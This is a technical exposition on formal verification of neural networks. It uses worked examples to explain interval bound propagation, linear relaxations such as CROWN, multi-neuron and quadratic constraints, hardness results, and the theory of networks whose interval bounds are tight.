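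An attention score is a sum of products, and one token can supply both the query and a key. If both are x, the score is x², which can't be negative, but interval multiplication can still give it a negative lower bound.

All the scores of a head also share one query. Suppose the query is a number in [-1, 1] and both keys are 5. The two scores are always equal, so each weight is exactly 1/2. But interval arithmetic gives each score the interval [-5, 5], which only limits each weight to between about 0.00005 and 0.99995. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore bounds the differences between scores directly, much as a verifier for classifiers does with class scores.

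Attention weights depend on the same tokens as the values they multiply, but IBP treats the two as independent. Suppose a head reads two tokens. The first has score and value x, and the second has score and value 0. The first token's weight is σ(x), so the output is x · σ(x), which is SiLU. For x in [-2, 0], the true range is [-0.28, 0]. IBP multiplies the weight interval [0.12, 0.5] by the value interval [-2, 0] and gets [-1, 0]. The lower bound of -1 is unreachable because it combines the value at x = -2 with the weight at x = 0.

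For this tiny head, a program can look up the minimum of SiLU, but a fast exact method for heads in general is unlikely to exist. Ataei proves that finding the largest output of a head is NP-hard when the query token and one other token vary in boxes, even if the values are constants. The proof encodes a graph in the weights of the score, so that the highest possible score gives the maximum number of edges that can run between two groups of the graph's nodes, which is known to be hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even approximate the largest output to within 1/200 of the output's true range for all such heads.

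Softmax is not the cause of this difficulty. If the query is fixed, each remaining token affects only its own score and value, and the problem becomes easy. Suppose we want to know whether the output, read as a single number, can exceed λ. Multiplying through by the denominator of the softmax turns this into the question whether

e^(s_1)·(v_1 - λ) + ... + e^(s_K)·(v_K - λ)

can be positive. Each term depends on a different token, so a program can maximise the terms one by one and then search for the largest λ that the output can reach.

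### Normalisation

Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, shifts and rescales each neuron's value. After training, the shift and scale are fixed, so the layer is an affine map and a program can bound each output exactly.

Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the mean of the d numbers in a token and divides by their standard deviation, so the shift and the scale depend on the input. A learned affine map usually follows.

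With two numbers, the calculation shows how much interval arithmetic can lose. The mean is (x1 + x2)/2 and the standard deviation is |x1 - x2|/2, so the first output is

(x1 - x2) / |x1 - x2|

The only possible outputs are (+1, -1), when x1 is larger, and (-1, +1), when x2 is larger. The result is undefined if x1 and x2 are equal.

Let x1 range over [3, 5] and x2 over [0, 2]. Then x1 is always larger than x2, so the first normalised output is always 1. Interval arithmetic puts the mean in [1.5, 3.5], x1 minus the mean in [-0.5, 3.5], and x2 minus the mean in [-3.5, 0.5]. Both squared deviations lie in [0, 12.25], so the standard deviation lies in [0, 3.5]. The last step divides by this interval, which contains zero, so interval arithmetic gives no finite bound on the output.

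Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the divisor is at least 0.0032 and the computed interval is finite, about [-158, 1107]. The true output hardly changes and stays above 0.9999. If the program first simplifies x1 minus the mean to (x1 - x2)/2, the numerator and divisor both have the interval [0.5, 2.5], which gives [0.2, 5] for the output. This interval is still too wide because interval arithmetic treats the numerator and divisor as independent, although they are almost the same number.

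A bound that doesn't depend on the input box can be tighter than these. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact sum of the squared outputs as d·s/(s + c), where s is the variance and c the small constant, so the sum is never more than d. The outputs also add up to zero, so if one of them is z, the other d - 1 add up to -z and their squares add up to at least z²/(d - 1). Therefore no output can be larger than √(d - 1) in absolute value. For d = 2 the limit is 1, which reduces [-158, 1107] to [-1, 1]. For GPT-2 small, a language model that represents each token with 768 numbers, the limit is about 27.7.

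### Measurements on a transformer

Exact solvers for ReLU networks don't carry over to transformers because linear arithmetic can't express the exponentials and divisions in softmax and layer normalisation (*Certified Mechanistic Edits*, 2026). Verifiers have therefore relied on approximate bounds. Since *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), these have usually been linear functions of the input instead of constants.

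Ataei compared several kinds of bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using five short texts. He let every token that a head reads vary within a small ball around its actual value after normalisation. The table shows how far each upper bound lay above the largest output that a search could find, divided by the width of the range of outputs. A value of 1 means the bound exceeded that output by the full width of the range. CROWN is a widely used method that computes linear bounds. The last column shows Ataei's own method, which tracks products of the varying quantities.

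| Radius of the ball, relative to the token | IBP | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

If IBP's lower bounds are about as loose as its upper ones, its tightness falls from about 0.06 in the first row to 0.025 in the last. Shrinking the ball helps IBP much less than it helps the other two methods, because IBP's excess shrinks only in proportion to the radius, like the range itself, while theirs shrinks roughly with the square of the radius. The tighter bounds take longer to compute, with CROWN needing about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head and Ataei's method about 22 seconds.

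These figures are for single attention heads and exclude layer normalisation. In another experiment, Ataei traced a change to one token through a whole block of GPT-2, including its normalisation, attention and GELU layers. He subtracted the part of the effect that is linear in the change and bounded the rest with CROWN. The bounds were about a hundred times too large. He calculated that most of this excess came from GELU and from the products of attention weights and values.

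## Computing a tighter range and what it costs

On GPT-2's attention heads, CROWN gave much tighter bounds than IBP, but its bounds were still above the largest outputs a search found. For a ReLU network, we can compute the exact range by solving a linear program for each activation pattern. However, there may be far too many patterns to do this, and complexity theory suggests that no other method is fast on every network.

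### Why the exact range is hard to compute

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier's search for an input on which a classifier fails is an instance of this problem.

In their work on universal approximation, Wang and colleagues prove that the range is hard even to approximate. They consider networks that take inputs in [0, 1] and return one output in [0, 1], and the task is to estimate both ends of the output range to within δ. If δ is 1/2 or more, 1/2 is always an acceptable estimate for both ends. For every smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and many other activation functions, and it sets no limit on the number of inputs.

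Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, much as Gaganov's proof turns one into a polynomial. We can build such a network with ReLU in three steps. Each variable q of the puzzle becomes an input x in [0, 1].

"q" becomes ReLU(2x - 1), and "not q" becomes ReLU(1 - 2x)
a clause whose terms add up to s becomes c = 1 - ReLU(1 - s)
the output for k clauses is ReLU(c1 + ... + ck - (k - 1))

If some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, the matching input of ones and zeros gives every clause the value 1, and the output is 1. If no choice does, we can still turn any input into a choice by reading each x above 1/2 as true and every other x as false. At least one clause is then false, so all its terms are 0 and its value is 0. The other clauses can't exceed 1, so the output is 0.

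The network's maximum is therefore 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Any upper bound guaranteed to exceed the maximum by less than 1 would be enough to determine whether a solution exists, and so would any estimate correct to within a constant factor, however large. As with Gaganov's polynomial, interval arithmetic returns [0, 1] whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

Wang and colleagues also show that the problem is coNP-hard, which concerns proofs that a network cannot reach an output. A single input is enough to prove that a network can reach an output, but no known kind of short proof covers every case where it cannot.

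These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast methods for a particular trained network. They also don't apply to some classes of network, such as networks known to be monotone in every input.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

The puzzle network needs one input for each variable, which leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the answer depends on the network's depth.

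They first give an algorithm that finds the exact maximum of a ReLU network over a box, or over any other region with flat faces. For d inputs and h hidden layers of width n, its running time is about

n^(h·d)

times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. The n neurons of the first layer switch on or off along n hyperplanes, which are lines when d = 2, and these cut the input space into at most about n^d regions. On each region the inputs of the second layer are affine functions, so the second layer cuts the region along n further hyperplanes, and so on through the network. The algorithm then solves one linear program for each final region.

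This is practical only for small d and h. Two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons give at most 5,051 regions. With three such layers, the formula gives 10^12. The method is infeasible for even a small image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels.

A much better exponent is unlikely. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a standard conjecture that the logic puzzles take time exponential in the number of variables. Froese and colleagues show that if it is true, every algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers, even a single hidden layer. This holds even if the algorithm only has to approximate the maximum over a box to within some factor.

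The proof for one hidden layer uses a puzzle about graphs. The nodes have k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all linked to each other. The network has one input for each colour, and every node has a number w. Three ReLUs make a narrow spike at w:

ReLU(8(x - w + 1/8)) - ReLU(16(x - w)) + ReLU(8(x - w - 1/8))

The spike has height 1 at x = w and is zero at distances of 1/8 or more from w. An input therefore selects a node by matching its number. For every link in the graph, the network adds a similar spike as a function of the sum of two inputs, and the nodes are numbered so that no two links have the same sum. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the three linked nodes, with one point for each node and one for each link. Otherwise it never exceeds 5. The network has only three inputs, even if the graph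 has thousands of nodes.

With a single input and a fixed number of hidden layers, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, because the number of regions is at most about n^h. But if the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for one input, and so is approximating the maximum within any factor.

One input is enough because a single number can encode many choices in its digits. Suppose x is 347. The first hidden layer uses two ReLUs per threshold to count how many of the thresholds 100, 200, ..., 900 the input has reached. The count is 3, so the network subtracts 300 and passes 47 to the next layer, which extracts the 4 in the same way. Later layers check whether the digits solve the puzzle. The theorem lets x be any real number, but the code for any solution lies between 0 and a known limit, so the problem is just as hard on that interval.

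### Cutting the input box into pieces

Verifiers therefore allow some excess and use computing time to reduce it. In the running example, the true range is [0, 2], and IBP gives [0, 4]. The classifier we built from this example has a score difference of 0.45·y - 1.2. To prove that the classifier is robust, a verifier needs an upper bound on y below 8/3, or about 2.67.

The simplest remedy is to cut the input box into pieces, run IBP on each, and take the smallest interval that contains all the results. Let us cut the range of x2 into p equal parts and leave x1 whole. A part with centre m has radius 1/p, so the upper ends are

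for a1: 1 + m + 1/p
for a2: 1 - m + 1/p

Neither is negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Their sum is 2 + 2/p. Since m cancels, this upper bound is the same for every part. The bound is 3 with two parts, 2.5 with four and 2.02 with a hundred. Four parts are enough to prove the classifier robust, but no number of parts removes the excess completely.

Cutting the range of x1 in half doesn't lower the upper bound on y. On the half where x1 lies in [0, 1], IBP gives [-1, 2] for both a1 and a2, so the bound is still 4. Further cuts to x1 don't help. Even if x1 is exactly 1, both intervals are [0, 2] and the bound is still 4, because the excess comes from x2, which enters a1 and a2 with opposite signs.

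A program therefore has to choose well which input to cut. In this example, x1 is the only input for which cutting is useless, but a program would choose it if it followed the plausible rule of cutting the input that can change the output most. The input x1 can change y by 2, while x2 can change it by at most 1.

Cutting the range of each of d inputs into p parts takes p^d runs of IBP. This may be feasible for an aircraft controller with a handful of inputs, but cutting every pixel's range in two for a 784-pixel image would take about 10^236 runs.

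### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic avoids much of the excess by tracking how each quantity depends on the inputs. It stores each quantity as a constant plus multiples of variables that range over [-1, 1]. The set of values this representation allows for a layer is a zonotope. Affine layers cause no excess, because the program adds up the multiples of each variable, so terms with opposite signs cancel. If every ReLU is stable, affine arithmetic gives the exact range.

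An unstable ReLU isn't affine, so the program replaces it with a line and a new variable for the error. For z in [-2, 2], ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. We can therefore write

ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with e in [-1, 1]

Each unstable neuron needs an error variable of its own. On the original box, the running example becomes

ReLU(a1) = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2
ReLU(a2) = (x1 - x2)/2 + 1/2 + e2/2
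y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2

Now x2 has cancelled, and y lies in [-1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than IBP's, but the lower bound is looser, and both intervals have a width of 4. The lower bound is negative because the strip between the two lines contains negative numbers, which ReLU never returns. A program can intersect the two intervals to get [0, 3], but this is still not tight enough to meet the target of 2.67.

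The result also depends on the slope of the line. Krukowski and colleagues use a family of lines with an adjustable parameter. One setting gives the slope 1/2, as above. The setting they recommend based on their experiments gives the slope 1/4 and the interval [-0.5, 3.5]. This interval is as wide as the one for slope 1/2, with a tighter lower bound and a looser upper bound.

Krukowski and colleagues measured the gains on trained image classifiers by choosing inputs close to the boundary between two classes and recording the width of the widest output interval. The outputs were probabilities, so a width of 1 means the bounds contain no information. IBP reached this width at fairly small perturbations, while affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds at large ones. The difference was smaller for networks trained with IBP.

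They also computed the smallest box around the outputs for 1,000 random points of each input box. Affine arithmetic's bounds came close to this sampled box on their medium and large convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the bounds are tight, because the sampled box always lies inside the true hull. But a bound much wider than the sampled box may also be tight. For example, the sum of 100 inputs in [-1, 1] ranges over [-100, 100], but 1,000 random points would typically give only about [-19, 19].

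The drawback of affine arithmetic is that its list of variables keeps growing. Krukowski and colleagues also tried doubletons, sets that use a rotated coordinate system, as Lohner's method does, to keep the accumulated errors in a limited number of variables. The bounds were nearly the same as with affine arithmetic, but the calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the widest layer's width, which made it too slow even for their small convolutional network on colour images.

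### Linear relaxations

The strip that affine arithmetic puts around a ReLU has parallel sides. CROWN and DeepPoly, which LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat as equivalent, allow the two sides to have different slopes. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], they use

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

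The program then works backwards from the output. In the running example the upper line for both neurons is z/2 + 1. Substituting it into y = ReLU(a1) + ReLU(a2), and then replacing a1 and a2 by their formulas, gives

y ≤ a1/2 + a2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

For the lower bound, α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives y ≥ a1 + a2 = 2·x1, which shows only that y ≥ -2. With α = 0, the range is [0, 3], the same as the intersection of the ranges from IBP and affine arithmetic.

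The program inserts numbers for x1 and x2 only at the end, so terms from different neurons can cancel first. In a deeper network, some neurons have negative coefficients. To get an upper bound on the output, the program must use those neurons' lower lines, so α can affect both ends of the range.

CROWN chooses the slopes α with a simple rule, and α-CROWN improves them with gradient descent. The search can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. In the running example, α-CROWN would move the slopes to 0. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the two best verifiers in the last two yearly verification contests.

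### IBP as the first step of a tighter method

A linear relaxation needs an interval [l, u] for every unstable ReLU to draw its lines. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, first runs IBP through the whole network and sorts the neurons into stable and unstable ones. It then computes tighter intervals for the unstable neurons, with a separate backward pass for each layer that needs one. A last backward pass bounds the output. CROWN-IBP, a variant that takes less computation, skips the tightening step and draws all lines from the IBP intervals.

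Wide intervals make the relaxation worse. If a ReLU's true input interval is [-1, 1] but the program has computed [-3, 3], the upper line at z = 0 has the value 1.5 instead of 0.5, while ReLU itself returns 0. If the true interval is [1, 2] and the computed one is [-1, 4], the program draws two lines for a neuron that needs no relaxation.

Luna keeps the IBP interval of every neuron that IBP has shown to be stable. This shortcut is harmless because the relaxation of a stable ReLU depends only on the sign of its input. LeCates and Wu justify it by stating that CROWN could not make these intervals tighter, which is wrong in general. On the box where x1 ranges over [2, 4], IBP gives [2, 10] for y and CROWN gives [4, 8], and another ReLU applied to y would be stable under either interval.

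Luna also skips the tighter calculation when only affine maps come before a neuron, on the grounds that IBP is exact there. This is true for one affine map but not for a chain of them, so this second shortcut can loosen the bounds. That rarely happens, because most networks put a nonlinear function between affine maps.

LeCates and Wu report that, on benchmarks from the 2025 contest, Luna's bounds are at least as tight as those of the leading α-CROWN implementation and its overall running time is shorter. Both programs use the same kind of relaxation, so the difference comes from details such as the order in which they improve the slopes and the intermediate intervals. Like most such tools, Luna doesn't round outward.

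### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

CROWN must choose one lower line for each ReLU, but a linear program can use the lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together. These two lines and the upper line enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU on its input interval.

In the running example, even the triangle gives [0, 3]. The linear program reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where a1 and a2 are both 1. ReLU would return 1 for each, but the triangle also allows 1.5, because (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU graph, (2, 2) with weight 3/4 and (-2, 0) with weight 1/4. Each neuron can have this average on its own, but both can't have it over the same weighted set of inputs. If they did, a1 and a2 would each be 2 with weight 3/4, so both would be 2 at once with weight at least 1/2, and no input produces that pair.

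Salman and colleagues named this limit the "convex relaxation barrier" in 2019. They solved the linear programs exactly for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. For most of these networks, the optimal relaxation did little to close the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could achieve. Better slopes alone therefore can't make such methods exact.

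Later methods relax small groups of neurons together. For the two neurons of the running example, the joint relaxation adds one inequality:

ReLU(a1) + ReLU(a2) ≤ 1 + (a1 + a2)/2

The two sides are equal at each corner of the diamond that the pairs (a1, a2) fill. The left side is convex and the right side is affine, so the inequality holds throughout the diamond. The right side equals 1 + x1, which is at most 2, and the upper bound is now exact.

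The gain depends on restricting a1 and a2 to the diamond. If the program uses only the fact that each lies in [-2, 2], it must also allow the pair (2, 2), where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. Over that square, the best joint upper bound is the sum of the two separate ones, so relaxing the neurons together gains nothing. A multi-neuron method therefore has to record relations between the neurons' inputs. The number of inequalities needed to describe the smallest convex set for a group can also grow exponentially with the size of the group, so practical methods keep the groups small.

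Even a joint relaxation of a whole layer is not always exact. Let x range over [-1, 1], and let the first layer compute h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x). At least one of them is always 0, so the smaller of the two is always 0 as well. A second layer can compute it as

h1 - ReLU(h1 - h2)

The smallest convex set around the true pairs (h1, h2) is a triangle that contains (1/2, 1/2), where this formula gives 1/2. A method that passes only a convex set from the first layer to the second therefore has an upper bound of at least 1/2. To get a bound below 1/2, the method has to analyze both layers together or split the input at x = 0.

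### Quadratic constraints and affine images

Another way to link neurons is to describe them with quadratic constraints. A ReLU returns either 0 or its input, so its output h and input z always satisfy

h² = h·z

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this equation describes ReLU exactly. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) builds on verifiers that use such constraints. These verifiers solve a semidefinite program to search for a weighted combination of the constraints that proves the desired bound.

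We can carry out such a proof by hand for the running example. Let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that y = h1 + h2. Adding their two quadratic equations and rearranging gives

(y - x1)² + (h1 - h2 - x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right side is at most 2, so y - x1 is at most √2 and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Each equation describes only one neuron, but the squares and products combine the two through their shared inputs. The bound isn't exact, but it is below 2.67, so it proves the classifier robust, which the triangle relaxation could not do.

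For ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues add constraints that couple several ReLUs and use tighter intervals for the neurons' inputs and outputs. For tanh and other functions, they construct new quadratic constraints for the given interval. They choose sample points on and off the graph, then fit a quadratic expression that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others. Because a finite sample can't prove that the expression is positive on the whole graph, they check this separately using a polynomial approximation of the function, allowing for the approximation error. They report tighter output sets for both kinds of network in their examples.

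The semidefinite program contains a matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron, which makes large networks hard to verify. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe such methods as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. They build a faster form of semidefinite reasoning into CROWN's backward pass by replacing the condition on the matrix with a stricter one that a graphics processor can handle quickly.

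They distinguish two sources of looseness in bound propagation. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of ReLU inputs with a larger one, and functional loss comes from using linear bounds that are not the best possible on the chosen set. They prove that α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box. In the running example, its lines are as good as any on the square, where the sum of the two ReLUs does reach 4 at the corner (2, 2). All the remaining excess comes from using the square instead of the diamond.

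Chiu and colleagues' new method keeps the affine image (the diamond in this example) and adapts the slopes of the linear bounds to it. On five classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images, they report that it raises the share of images with a robustness proof by between 17% and 57.5% over earlier methods. With branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, they report an improvement of between 27% and 63.5%.

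These gains are for inputs in a ball, where the Euclidean distance from the original image is limited, rather than in a box. The smallest box around a ball is a loose bound because, in n dimensions, its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Some of the improvement comes from avoiding this looseness, so the gain may be smaller for inputs in a box. Chiu and colleagues describe how to extend the method to boxes.

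### Exact solvers and the cost of each method

Exact solvers remove the remaining excess by deciding for each unstable ReLU whether it is active. A common formulation gives each one a variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z - l·(1 - s)

The constraints force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. Letting s be any number between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the running example, the false maximum of 3 occurs with s = 3/4 for both neurons.

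In branch and bound, a solver fixes one neuron at a time, relaxes the others and abandons a case once its bound is good enough. For the running example, suppose it first fixes the neuron that receives a1. If that neuron is inactive, the relaxation gives y ≤ 2. If it is active, the relaxation gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1

which can still be 3, at the corner (1, 1). The solver then has to fix the other neuron too. If both are active, y is 2·x1, and if only the first is active, y is x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2, so three cases are enough to prove the exact upper bound.

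The table compares the methods on the running example and gives the approximate work for a network with about n inputs and L layers of n neurons each, where k is the number of unstable ReLUs.

| Method | Range of y | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | L·n² |
| IBP with x2 cut into four parts | [0, 2.5] | 4·L·n², but p^n·L·n² if every input has p parts |
| Affine arithmetic | [-1, 3] | L·n²·(n + k) at most |
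| CROWN, with tighter intervals for all neurons | [0, 3] | L²·n³ |
| α-CROWN | [0, 3] | The work of CROWN, repeated at every step of the search |
| Triangles in a linear program | [0, 3] | A linear program with about L·n variables |
| Both neurons jointly | [0, 2] | Can grow exponentially with the size of the group |
| Exact solver | [0, 2] | Up to 2^k linear programs |

For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the formulas give about 10^7 multiplications for IBP and 10^11 for CROWN. Much of CROWN's work is computing intervals for the 10,000 hidden neurons. If IBP shows that 99% of them are stable, a verifier needs tighter intervals for only about 100, which cuts this work by a factor of about 100. If the IBP intervals are so loose that most neurons look unstable, running IBP first saves very little work.

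## Can a network be chosen so that interval arithmetic is exact?

The methods so far take the network as given and use more computation to bound it. We could also change the network. Many networks compute the same function, and IBP can return a different interval for each, so there may be one for which plain IBP is tight.

### One function, two networks

Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Each of these ReLU networks computes it:

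g1(x) = 1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1)
g2(x) = ReLU(1 - ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. In g1, the two ReLUs have the intervals [0, 2] and [0, 1], so IBP returns [-1, 2]. In g2, the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 2], the difference lies in [-1, 1], and the outer ReLU returns [0, 1]. IBP is exact for g2 on every input interval because x occurs only once in its formula. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) use the same function to make this point in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. On the input interval [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one of their networks and [0, 1] for the other.

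A loose bound on one network therefore doesn't show that intervals are unsuited to the function it computes.

### Nearly ideal bounds for every continuous function

Baader and colleagues prove that every continuous function has a network with nearly ideal interval bounds. Let f be continuous on a closed, bounded region, and choose any tolerance δ above zero. Then there is a single ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

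[l + δ, u - δ] is contained in the IBP interval of n on B, which is contained in [l - δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. If f ranges from 0 to 10 and δ is 1, there are 20 slices. At a point where f is 3.2, the first six slices contribute 0.5 each, the seventh contributes 0.2 and the rest contribute nothing. Each slice has its own small network, whose IBP interval always stays within [0, δ/2]. IBP returns exactly δ/2 on a box where f stays at least δ/2 above the slice, and exactly zero on a box where f stays at least δ/2 below it.

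For a given box, the slices far below l and far above u therefore cause no error. Each slice well between l and u gets the interval [0, δ/2], which is exact because f passes through it. Adding the intervals introduces no further error, because every slice reaches its minimum and maximum where f does. Only the intervals for the two slices nearest l and the two nearest u can be wrong, each by at most δ/2, so each end of the final interval is off by at most δ.

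To build the network for one slice, we lay a fine grid over the region. For every box on which f is high enough to fill the slice, we take the smallest grid box around it and add a bump, a function that equals 1 on the grid box and drops to 0 before the next grid points. The network adds up all the bumps and caps the sum s at 1:

1 - ReLU(1 - s)

If an input box lies inside one of these grid boxes, the bump for that grid box is exactly 1 and the others are at least 0. The sum is therefore at least 1, so the cap returns exactly 1, however loose the intervals of the other bumps are. If f is low on the input box, the box touches none of the bumps, so all of them are exactly 0.

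Baader and colleagues work through the example f(x) = 3x - x³ on [-2, 2] with five slices of height 0.8, so δ, which is twice the slice height, is 1.6. On the input interval [-1, 1], f ranges over [-2, 2] and IBP returns [-2, 1.2]. This interval misses the values of f above 1.2, but it is sound for the network, which only approximates f.

The networks are enormous. A bump in m dimensions needs only about 10·m ReLUs, but the construction may need a bump for every box in the grid. Even with two grid steps per pixel, an image of 784 pixels has 6^784 grid boxes, or about 10^610. Baader and colleagues leave for future work the question of how large such networks need to be, and they don't give a method for training them.

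They conclude that if a trained network is accurate and robust, then some other network is about as accurate, and IBP can prove about as much for it as a complete verifier can for the original. If certified training doesn't find that network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. The construction is large, so the architecture may well have been too small.

A fast general way of building such networks is unlikely to exist. Wang and colleagues derive this from their theorem that approximating a network's range is NP-hard. Suppose a fast program could convert any network with inputs and output in [0, 1] into one whose IBP intervals are within some δ < 1/2 of the original's ranges. A single run of IBP on the new network, over the whole input box, would then approximate the original network's range. The same argument applies to any kind of enclosure that a program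 can compute quickly.

### Other activation functions and floating-point numbers

Wang and colleagues extend the approximation theorem to activation functions they call squashable. The basic kind never decreases and levels off on both sides, like the sigmoid and tanh. Other functions qualify if a small network of copies has this shape. ReLU does, because

ReLU(1 - ReLU(-x))

is 0 up to x = -1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Softplus and ELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, qualify by the same formula. If we multiply the input of such a function by a large number, it becomes almost a step, and the difference of two steps is almost 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. These differences are the material for the bumps.

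For networks that run in floating point, no tolerance is needed. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves that any target function, continuous or not, has a network whose computed interval is exact on every box with coordinates between -1 and 1. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of the target on the box, after rounding the target to floating-point numbers. The theorem covers ReLU, GELU, the sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions. So for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust using interval arithmetic.

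Exactness is possible here because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, so the network has to match a finite list of boxes and ranges. The list is still very long, since about two billion 32-bit numbers lie between -1 and 1. The proof also needed a new construction, because the network that Baader and colleagues use to compute the smaller of two numbers fails under floating-point rounding. It adds and subtracts the two numbers, so if one is 1 and the other is tiny, both results round to 1 and the network returns 0 instead of the tiny number.

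Rounding also lets networks compute functions that they couldn't compute over the real numbers. The theorem holds even for networks whose activation function is the identity, which over the real numbers can compute only affine maps. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, x + 1000 - 1000 gives 0 for x = 4 and 10 for x = 6, so two additions behave like a step function.

### Three points at every radius below 1

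Over the real numbers, the small tolerance δ can't be removed. Mirman and colleagues show this with three points on a line. The output should be negative at -2 and 2, and positive at 0. Intervals of radius below 1 around these points don't overlap, and 1 - |x| has the right sign on all of them. But no ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or layout, lets IBP prove the right signs at every radius below 1.

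Suppose there were such a network f. It would be positive between -1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(-1) = f(1) = 0. The proof then uses a general theorem about ReLU networks with one input. If such a network takes the same value at two points, its IBP output includes that value on some interval strictly between them. Since f is 0 at both -1 and 1, its IBP output includes 0 on some interval [a, b] strictly between -1 and 1. Some interval [-r, r] with r below 1 contains [a, b]. Widening the input never removes values from the IBP output, so the output on [-r, r] also includes 0, and IBP cannot prove that f is positive on [-r, r].

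The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) shows why the general theorem holds. Its output is 1 at both x = -1 and x = 1, where the pairs of ReLU outputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The midpoint of these pairs, (1/2, 1/2), also sums to 1. Even on the smaller input interval [-1/2, 1/2], the IBP box contains this midpoint, so IBP returns [0, 1], although |x| never exceeds 1/2 there.

The same thing happens whenever an addition gives two different pairs the same sum, because their midpoint has that sum too. A ReLU maps two different numbers to the same value only if that value is zero, and then it maps everything between them to zero as well. Mirman and colleagues use these facts in a proof by induction over the network's operations.

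The theorem also applies to the running example. When x1 = 0, the output y is |x2|, which is 1 at both x2 = -1 and x2 = 1. So every ReLU network that computes y has loose IBP bounds on some box.

The obstacle comes from building the function out of ReLUs. If the network could use the absolute value as an activation function, and the program treated it as a single operation, 1 - |x| would pass the test. IBP would return [1 - r, 1] around 0 and [-1 - r, r - 1] around each of the other points, with the right sign for every r below 1. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to bounded monotone activations but not to the absolute value. In their preliminary experiments, however, such activations didn't make networks easier to train or to prove robust.

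### Why the two theorems don't conflict

The approximation theorem lets us choose a tolerance and then find a network that meets it. The three-point task instead requires one network to work at every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the intervals reach points where the output of any continuous classifier is close to zero, so even a very small error can give a bound the wrong sign.

For any single radius below 1, a small network is enough. Take

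h(x) = 1 - 2·ReLU(1 - ReLU(50x + 50.5)) - 2·ReLU(1 - ReLU(50.5 - 50x))

The first nested pair of ReLUs is a steep step that equals 1 up to x = -1.01 and 0 from x = -0.99 onward. The second is its mirror image on the right. At radius 0.99, both steps are constant on each of the three input intervals, so IBP returns exactly 1 for the interval around 0 and -1 for the other two.

The network h has the right sign at every radius below 1, but IBP can prove this only for radii below 0.995. At larger radii, the interval around 0 includes the edges of both steps, and IBP allows both steps to be partly on at once, even though no input is near both -1 and 1. Steeper steps move the limit closer to 1, but by the impossibility theorem no network closes the gap completely.

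### One hidden layer and total variation

The steps in h need two ReLUs in a row. With only one hidden layer, IBP can fail even at a small fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues consider the points 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and networks that return exactly 1 or -1 at these points. If there are at least

2/α (rounded up) + 5

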